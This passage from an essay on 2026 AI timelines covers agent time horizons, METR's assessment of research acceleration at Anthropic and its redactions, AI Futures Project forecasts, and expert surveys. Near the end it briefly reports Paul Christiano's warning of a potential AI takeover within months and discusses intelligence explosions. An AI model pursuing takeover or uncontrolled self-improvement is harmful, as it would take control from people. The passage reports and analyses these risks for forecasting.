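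The 80% figure is also fragile, because it lies far below the shortest tasks in the calculation. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would change by only a few minutes. The 80% figure is similarly sensitive to impossible requests. If a quarter of what researchers asked for could not be done as written, even a perfect agent would succeed only 75% of the time and would have no 80% horizon. Naam allowed for this and reports that his conclusions hold under other reasonable allowances, but the size of the allowance is still an estimate.

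### What the company records can hide

OpenAI warned that part of the rise in its agents' success since March may come from changes in the tasks researchers choose to give them rather than from better models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The effect could be large because success varies widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 72% of the time when answering technical questions but only 29% of the time when building environments for training and testing models, the Russian technology site ixbt reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

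Suppose researchers delegated only two kinds of task, monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing code that serves models to users (25%). If monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. A change in the mix of tasks can also hide improvement. Someone who has learned to trust an agent may start giving it the awkward two-hour jobs she used to do herself, so the success rate could stay flat even as the agent gets better.

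OpenAI's way of measuring success probably makes its agents look more capable than they are. Its September analysis left out every task whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, which presumably happens most often with messy work. A person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so a plain success rate would overstate what agents do alone. The November figures count only work done without help, but an agent's mistakes can still go unnoticed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the company's finding that work that looks finished can contain errors that take people a lot of time to correct.

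METR also bases its task lengths on how long newcomers to a project take, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the difference in how an hour is defined would account for most of the 33-fold gap, leaving a factor of about three, or less than two doublings.

Nobody can run the same comparison for Anthropic, because the company hasn't released the data. Naam complains that it also made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a recent report, which found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. His conclusion therefore covers only two of the three leading companies, and Anthropic may be the furthest ahead in automating its research. Google's own account does support him. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for that model, finds that AI research has not accelerated significantly from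 end to end, although agents are taking over some parts of it.

The best reply to Naam is that messiness may make tasks harder for AI without slowing its rate of improvement. According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR's original study found that messy tasks were harder for AI than for people, but that AI improved on them at a similar rate. If that holds for real work, AI would handle long tasks there a year or two later than on benchmarks. The study's tasks were still tidier than a working day at OpenAI, though four months of data from one company is weak evidence that AI improves at a different rate on real work.

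### Research without a test to pass

Timothy Lee says benchmarks leave out several features of real work. Tasks connect to other tasks and to other people, goals shift during a project, and colleagues may disagree at the end about whether someone did the job well. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, host Rob Wiblin lists the difference between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. There are still few experiments on it, and they are odd. In one, AI managers run a real cafe and shop and have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

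AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more controlled experiment. A team based at Princeton asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave the questions to agents along with six days, computing power and thousands of dollars of credit. The researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

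Both agents stopped with hours left and less than half of their credit spent. They had proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but dropped them after testing them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. They also had AI reviewers check their drafts. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing results.

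Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach because they had spent months on it. Judging from the logs, though, working for longer would probably not have been enough to save these projects. The agents also needed to recognize when a line of work was going badly and start again, which tasks with a clear pass mark seldom test.

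The result also bears on recursive self-improvement. In September, Naam estimated in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be the next to do so. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, is a recent example. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. As she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by March she thought this was much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

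The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a reason to think AI could suddenly become good at AI research, as it did at some kinds of mathematics. He argues that in both, persistence and breadth lead to many fairly easy discoveries. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* sets his argument beside Naam's. AI experiments can be scored, much as proofs can be checked, but running one can take days and a lot of expensive hardware, and a good score on a small model may not hold for a large one. Patel's comparison becomes much stronger if researchers find a way to tell early, without much time or hardware, which ideas will work.

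OpenAI's next reports will be a fair test of Naam's view. Starting from 16 minutes, a doubling every four months would bring the 80% horizon to a little over two hours by October 2027. If it gets there on a similar mix of tasks, progress on real work is keeping pace with progress on the benchmark, and the gap only appeared to be widening. A horizon of 25 or 30 minutes by then would strongly support his view.

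### LeCun and the physical world

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to the systems themselves, not to how people measure them. He agrees that language models are useful and have a market. But in *AI for the Real World*, he told Gamble "Absolutely no" when asked whether they will lead to human-level intelligence. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he said that hundreds of billions of dollars depended on the assumption that they will, and he called that assumption "complete BS".

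LeCun's argument starts from the fact that a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The possible pieces form a fixed list, so the model can give each one a probability. Nobody can list every possible next moment of a video, and most of what changes, such as the movement of leaves in the background, is unpredictable and doesn't matter. Yet a person who reaches for a glass has some idea of what will happen if she knocks it. He calls the ability to predict the result of an action a "world model" and considers it the basis of planning, because it lets an agent compare several actions before taking one.

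In French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on what comes after LLMs*, LeCun concludes that language models can't predict the consequences of what they do and therefore can't plan. His alternative, JEPA, learns to predict an abstract summary of what comes next rather than individual pixels. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build such systems, so he has a stake in the failure of language models, just as Altman has in their success.

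The claim that these systems "can't plan" no longer describes their abilities well. GPT-6 Astra had to plan several moves ahead to play the ARC-AGI-3 games as efficiently as it did. OpenAI also announced that its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. LeCun could answer that the models found these solutions by some process other than planning with a world model. That may be true, but his claim would then be about how the systems work internally, and it would be little help in predicting what they will be able to do in 2028.

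His argument is stronger for physical tasks, though it has weakened even there. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes a series of tests in which people and models worked with a robot. People who had a model's help needed 181 minutes to complete all the tasks. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, finished all but one in 9 minutes and 35 seconds. It failed to return a ball it had hit to its starting point, which people had also found hard. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, and a short list of tasks for one robot doesn't show that a model could cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. But a model trained largely on text did far better than one would expect if it had no usable grasp of physical cause and effect.

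A robot run by a language model would refute LeCun's thesis if it learned to do housework in homes it had never seen, with about as much practice as a person needs. Until that happens, the results in software and mathematics leave the thesis open. Hassabis once included the physical skill of athletes in AGI, and by that definition he would have had to agree that something was missing. But LeCun's thesis doesn't imply that AGI is far off. If world models progress as quickly as his investors must hope, AGI could come soon by a different route.

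### Marcus and the low bar

In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, and people on social media reacted with alarm. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus pointed out that the headline figure, the model's time horizon, was the length of task at which it fails half the time. He called reliability the key problem of generative AI and noted that nobody had data at 95% or 99% success. He added that the tasks all concerned software. A model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily do other things that take a person 16 hours, or even two, such as watching a new film and discussing its plot sensibly.

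His argument is strongest for jobs with many steps. If an agent gets each step of a 20-step job right 95% of the time, it completes the whole job without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 82% of the time. An agent can therefore look nearly perfect on each step and still be too unreliable to do the job alone.

But that calculation assumes that mistakes are never corrected. If a test exposes them, an agent can try again, and four independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, give a 94% chance that at least one succeeds. The emptysqua.re review therefore treats the existence of a reliable test for the result as the most important question about a month-long task. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) extends the point to whole fields, noting that AI gets fast feedback in weather forecasting but not in the search for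 a cancer cure. Marcus's objection is thus weak for most programming but strong for a legal opinion or a hiring decision, where a second attempt helps only if somebody can tell which attempt is better.

Marcus conceded that METR's 80% chart has the same general shape as the 50% one, only much lower. If it keeps that shape, requiring more reliability delays the milestones but does not prevent them. The figures OpenAI published six months later may support his case better than any evidence he had in May. They are compatible with an 80% horizon that barely changed between March and October while agents made large gains on longer tasks.

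He also credits much of the recent progress to what he calls symbolic tools, meaning conventional software such as code interpreters, automatic checks and harnesses. He thinks this vindicates his old view that neural networks need such help, and the effect of harnesses on scores supports him. Whether the progress came from the models or the tools hardly matters to a company that wants to know when AI can do a job, but it matters for forecasts that assume a bigger model and a bigger budget will be enough.

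Marcus's 2026 argument is easier to test than LeCun's because he says which numbers are missing. His argument would mostly fail if METR or an AI company showed that agents could finish day-long jobs 99% of the time in several kinds of work besides software.

### Karpathy's decade

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led self-driving at Tesla, told Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was still about a decade away. Karpathy thought that agents at the time were too unreliable to do an employee's work, and that they lacked memory and continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use. Cahn counted the interview among those that marked a turning point in Silicon Valley's mood.

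The last two matter in ordinary office work. A new office assistant who hears that a client hates long emails will write short ones the next day. When a user corrects a model, the model itself normally doesn't change, and the correction survives only if other software saves it as text and gives it to the model again. This works for one client's taste in emails, but less well for the thousands of small things that a person picks up in a year and could never write down.

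Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from August 2025, is more tentative about what is missing. Its author suggests memory, continuous learning and perhaps judgment or insight, but says that all of these are debatable and that he doesn't know. He compares AI to the computer graphics he used to see at an annual conference. Each year's films looked astonishingly real to him until he saw the next year's, which had something the earlier ones lacked, such as realistic hair movement. If AI is similar, today's list of missing abilities is probably too short. This is a reason to expect longer timelines, although no evidence could fully refute the argument.

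The usual reply is that engineers can work around a missing ability. The harness that preserved Astra's reasoning on ARC-AGI-3 raised its score sharply, although the model had learned nothing new. Todd argues in *The most important graph in AI* that, with a little oversight, AI that can work for several weeks could probably handle projects that take several years, because people can divide them into shorter pieces. But someone still has to choose the pieces and notice when the plan is wrong, which the agents in the Princeton experiment did poorly.

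There are also signs that AI is getting better at judgment. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pre-training researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one of them credited it with key insights, according to Infobae. Researchers in other areas still credited every idea to people. One employee had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

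Karpathy estimated in October 2025 that AGI was a decade away. Opus 4.6, Mythos and Astra did not exist then, so anyone who quotes the estimate should also give its date. The case for it has weakened most on dependable agents, at least in programming, and least on continual learning. Benaich forecasts an agent that halves its failure rate after a month on the job, which is almost exactly the result that would undermine the continual learning argument. Karpathy's estimate points to 2035, which is far away only compared with forecasts of 2027.

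### More code than finished software

If AI were close to doing most valuable work, its effects should be visible in what companies produce. The clearest evidence so far comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

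Both figures can be true of an excellent coding tool. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work on a release, and AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast while design, review, testing and approval take as long as before. The whole process then takes 77% of its former time, which allows 30% more releases. The gap would be the same if the tool wrote perfect code, so it doesn't prove that AI's abilities are overrated, as skeptics sometimes say such gaps do. It does count against the claim that AGI has arrived under OpenAI's definition, since a system that met that definition would do the design and testing too. Andreessen's explanation, that institutions hold AI back, fits poorly here because most software needs no license or official approval.

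Research at OpenAI shows a similar pattern. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year, and agents ran for 11 times as long per researcher as in May. When staff were asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a model from 2024. The 40% figure is high, but to count as an automated coder, a system must be worth giving up all of a company's human software engineers to keep.

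eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that more hours of agent work don't demonstrate a matching amount of science. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the capabilities index, against 14 a year on Epoch's since late 2024. The two indexes use different tests, so even that small difference may not be real. Research also takes months to reach a finished model, and most of the increase in agent use came after May, so the models released in the first half of 2027 will be better evidence of what all that extra work achieved.

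## The METR report on Anthropic and the forecasts for 2027

Naam's figures on real work don't include Anthropic. In autumn 2026, however, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) into 2027.

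### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for data analysis.

The investigators held about fifteen interviews with key staff. The report extracts in thezvi also list benchmark scores, records of computing power and headcount, spending on agents, counts of code changes, and surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them. Some scores came from three models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express, these were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and finished training between July and October.

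METR relied on Anthropic for help as well as access, so its assessment was not wholly independent. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analyzing data and commenting on METR's work. METR thought they were probably the two people at the company who knew most about measuring the speed-up, so their help presumably prevented mistakes. The interviews excluded some especially sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information.

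Anthropic also had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the investigators say they could share their broadest conclusions freely, but the company removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The investigators kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say which findings depended on the missing material.

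### How much faster

METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The public evidence for this comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

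A confidence interval covers only the noise in the data under one method of analysis. When METR tried other reasonable methods, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look larger than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.4 could understate the acceleration at Anthropic.

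The ratio also depends on whether the earlier period was typical. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the typical rate was 13, the acceleration would be about 1.5 rather than 1.9. METR itself raises this possibility, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes, and warns that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate real improvement.

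The result depends heavily on the newest models. Anthropic's document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz concedes in thezvi that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress, which fits the steady trend on Epoch's public index. Outsiders therefore can't yet reproduce the part of the data that best supports a doubling.

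### Why it is faster

The computing power used for training kept growing and contributing to progress, but METR is confident that its growth did not speed up enough to explain the acceleration.

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% estimate applies to October 2026, not the whole preceding year.

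Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant. METR found no highly significant autonomous contributions by AI to the most important stages of training, though it saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. The doubling is therefore evidence that people with very good tools can do research much faster. It doesn't show whether AI could keep up that pace without people, as a SAR would have to.

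METR also saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in its current view.

### Twelve times as productive

Employees' own estimates were far higher than a doubling. In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

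METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff answered them with little effort. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier survey at the company for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how badly calibrated such answers can be. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Models have improved a lot since then, but people may still be poor judges of how long a job would have taken without help.

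It is also unclear what "12 times as productive" means. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a strict reading, in which AI is as useful as having every technical employee work at four times normal speed, including when they think and meet as well as when they code. Redwood, an AI safety group, considered that very unlikely. Someone answering a quick poll may instead be thinking of a script that took ten minutes instead of two hours.

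Even a perfectly accurate twelvefold gain for individuals would not make the company's progress 12 times as fast, because research also needs experiments, and experiments need computing power. Economists often describe this kind of dependence with a formula such as

pace = L^0.3 × C^0.7

where L is the amount of effective research labor and C is the computing power for experiments, each compared with its normal level. The exponents here are only an illustration. If labor rises twelvefold and computing power stays at its normal level, the pace rises by a factor of 12^0.3, or about 2.1. So the polls and METR's estimate could both be right, although METR's reasons for distrusting the polls would still stand.

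By the same formula, AI would have to make researchers about six times as productive to raise the overall pace 1.7 times through labor alone. The AI Futures Project also says, without using these particular numbers, that speeding up all of a company's progress by a given factor is a much bigger achievement than making its employees more productive by the same factor.

### From a doubled pace to 1.7

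Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, started from METR's two central guesses, that progress was twice as fast and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Different causes of a faster pace multiply one another, so the natural way to take 80% of a doubling is to use 0.8 as an exponent:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The remaining causes contribute a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and 1.74 × 1.15 is about 2, the full doubling. The group rounds the part due to AI to 1.7.

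Both of METR's guesses are loose, and other values within its range lead to very different results.

| Overall pace compared with before | Part due to AI, if AI explains half | Part due to AI, if AI explains 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 times | 1.18 | 1.31 |
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 3 times | 1.73 | 2.41 |

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If the estimate of 1.4 with all developers' models is correct, his forecast was close, and METR's finding is much less surprising.

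In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI does not speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 until the spring of 2027, which is why the AI Futures Project says that reality is five months ahead of the scenario. This comparison covers the speed-up due to AI, not how capable the models are. By Lifland and Kokotajlo's own grading, measurable progress was behind the scenario's pace until at least July. Both can be true, because AI can be speeding up progress more than the scenario predicted even if progress so far has been behind it.

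### From a speed to a date

A speed gives no date until someone also estimates how far away the milestone is. One way to express the distance, D, is in years of progress at the old pace. At a constant speed s, the journey takes D / s years. But if better AI keeps speeding up research, s itself grows. If it doubles every year, the time needed is

t = log₂(1 + D × ln 2 / s)

where s is the speed at the start. A doubling every year is close to what the AI Futures Project's figures imply, since it considers a speed-up due to AI of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. The table shows how many years the journey would take under different assumptions.

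| Distance in years at the old pace | Constant speed of 1.4 | Constant speed of 2 | Speed of 2, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

At a constant doubled pace, a SAR would arrive by the end of 2027 only if it was no more than about 2.3 years away at the old pace of progress in early November 2026. If the pace doubled every year, it could be up to about 3.5 years away. Acceleration also makes the distance matter less, since a milestone four times as far away takes only about 14 months longer to reach. Someone who expects the speed-up to grow can therefore be quite unsure how hard the remaining problems are and still give a narrow range of dates.

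### The AI Futures Project's update

METR's finding did not fit the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which were less than three months old. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model, Daniel Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on a SAR before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median for one had been around 2030.

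Lifland and colleagues responded with several quick extrapolations as well as a revised use of their full model.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line until AI has enough research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
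| Extend the growth in the extra speed-up that comes with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, on the assumption that software improvements can sustain an acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but several of the methods use data from Anthropic over the same months. If those months were unusual, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason. The productivity method relies on self-reports like those METR calls very weak, and the group acknowledges that these may be too optimistic. Most of the simple methods leave out any further acceleration from automation. Including it would make their dates earlier.

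The full model simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions, and the group got the February date by discarding those that didn't match METR's finding. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 40 in every 1,000 would have remained. The remaining futures are those in which AI research takes off unusually early, so they reach a SAR quickly. In the typical remaining future, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That's hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI had made no major contribution to the key stages of training on its own.

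If a model gives an outcome less than a 4% chance and the outcome then seems to happen, either an unlikely event occurred, or the model or the observation was wrong. The filter treats the observation as correct. Someone who had expected a factor of 1.3 and gave that expectation the same weight as METR's estimate would arrive at about 1.5. The group also tried requiring a factor of only 1.2 in May, which made the forecast dates later. It looked for the flaw in its model but reached no strong conclusion, and it published the post quickly with a warning that it might contain errors.

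The forecasters' own medians for a SAR, which also draw on other evidence, fall between May and November 2027. They give a 35 to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. A forecaster at the top of that range thinks TED-AI will probably arrive by then, so at most a few months would separate an AI that surpasses the best researchers from one that surpasses top experts in virtually everything.

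All of this assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the group itself is calling for a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster thinks a SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if there is no such slowdown, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond the year. Her unconditional probability is 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. She can therefore accept the conditional forecast and still think a SAR in 2027 is less likely than not.

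### Different forecasts from the same report

Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He writes in thezvi that he would be surprised but not shocked if, without any slowdown, nothing close to a SAR existed at the end of 2028. METR's report barely changed his mind, because he already believed what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their own progress. He suspects that some people are now overreacting after ignoring the evidence for months, and he warns that small errors in measuring an acceleration can shift the forecast dates a lot. He thinks a plan should work whether the decisive events come in 2027 or later.

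Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the organization from which METR later grew, gave three days of talks about the situation and an interview to Dwarkesh Patel. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Christiano said that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. A warning that something terrible could happen within a year may be justified at a probability of 10%, so this potential takeover can't be compared with the AI Futures Project's medians as if it were a forecast of an even earlier date.

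From METR's report and Anthropic's policy, it looked to Ajeya Cotra as if the company had already crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration". She credits the investigation to colleagues at METR. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious. It found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

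Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize and a longtime skeptic of very fast takeoffs, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. An intelligence explosion is self-improvement in which each advance in AI makes the next come faster. This is different from the arrival of a SAR, although a SAR might well set it off. Even Erdil's figure is high for such an event, and a chance that large within little more than two years would be enough to change most long-term plans.

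Computing power is one source of the disagreement. In the formula above, more research labor always helps, even if the gains shrink. But some experiments may be impossible to avoid or speed up. If 45% of the time needed for an advance goes to waiting for such experiments, and AI speeds up only the rest, the pace of progress is almost the same as in the formula today but very different later.

| Research labor compared with normal | Pace if labor can partly replace computing power | Pace if 45% of the time is fixed |
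|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 times | 7.9 | 2.2 |

METR's headline number fits both the middle and last columns. Someone who trusts the middle column will see a doubled pace as an early point on a rising curve, while someone who trusts the last column will think most of the gain has already come. METR also saw no bottleneck ahead, which favors the middle column, at least for the next year. But METR isn't confident in that finding, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

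Diminishing returns raise a similar problem, because each improvement takes more work as researchers use up the easier ideas. Self-improvement accelerates only if better AI adds research effort faster than the problems get harder. If the first doubling of AI's efficiency takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, four doublings take just under three years. If each takes 20% more time instead, the four take almost five and a half years. Naam considers the feedback far too weak to sustain itself. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only by assuming that software progress can keep accelerating without more chips.

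The forecasters also disagree about research judgment, the skill that separates a SAR from an automated coder. Mowshowitz says AI research still needs people mainly because they have better ideas. If judgment improves along with everything else on the index, extending the index is a sensible way to forecast a SAR. But if judgment improves more slowly, the AECI could keep rising at double speed while people still have to choose the experiments. The most direct public evidence favors this second view, because Kinniment and colleagues found that judgment lags in public models. The unreleased models may well have better judgment.

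Benjamin Todd's forecast shows how much can depend on the choice of curve. He extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and forecast that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through those two figures reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve, the usual pattern for a new technology, reaches 90% by about February 2027. People still supervised the work that Claude "led", so even 100% on this measure would not amount to a SAR.

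### The argument over the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day METR's report came out. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that a precise account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive. It would also show other companies how to go faster, he said, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He said he shared many of METR's conclusions, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

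His argument is convincing for research methods. If one change to training had produced half of the acceleration, publishing it would help every competitor, including those that are less careful about safety. The argument is less convincing for evidence about how large the acceleration is or how long it might last, unless describing that evidence would reveal the methods. METR says this is true of some of it, because certain redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what they cover.

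Anthropic's August risk report gives the critics a reason not to leave such decisions to the company. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public wording accurately reflected the central estimate but concealed how close it was to two and how unsure the company was of it.

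Overall, METR judged that the public report "understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time of METR's assessment, which gave it an interest in what outsiders believed. It isn't clear which way this would bias the company, since fast progress may attract investors, while a finding that AI is close to improving itself may attract regulators.

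Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions, though he prefers a redacted report to none. He backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers read the whole report (about 100 pages as METR submitted it) without giving it to competitors. This would address McCandlish's objection better than full publication would. Another approach would be to give a second team with different expectations, such as one that included Erdil, the same access METR had and publish only its numbers. METR admits that its evidence has several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers are unsure how to combine them, so a second team could reach quite different conclusions.

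If Anthropic releases Models 2, 3 and 4, Epoch and others can publicly test whether the steeper trend holds on benchmarks that Anthropic didn't choose. Those tests won't show how much of the improvement came from AI, the number that moved the AI Futures Project's forecast into 2027.

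## How surveys, forecasters and company leaders have scored

The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 comes from a handful of people who work almost entirely on such forecasts. In surveys, much larger groups of experts have predicted human-level AI 15 to 70 years later than that. We can now check some of these experts' predictions about AI, and some by company leaders, to see who came closer.

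### What larger groups expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round of 20 April to 11 May. Its AGI is a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. (A footnote describes the standard differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.)

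The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People often quote the 2050 median without its condition. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls around 2057. This estimate is approximate because it treats the median answers to several questions as if one person had given them.

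AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks about "high-level machine intelligence", AI that can "unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Its latest survey collected answers in December 2024 but came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group invited authors from six leading AI venues at 19,874 email addresses, that about 10% responded, and that 1,580 remained in the analysis. They gave a 50% chance that such AI would exist by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

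When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the date was 2098. The two events are almost the same, since an occupation consists of tasks. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap, though differences in definition and wording probably contribute. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap among 2,778 researchers. The dates also depend on the analysis. Each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts have to choose how to fit a curve to each set and how to combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

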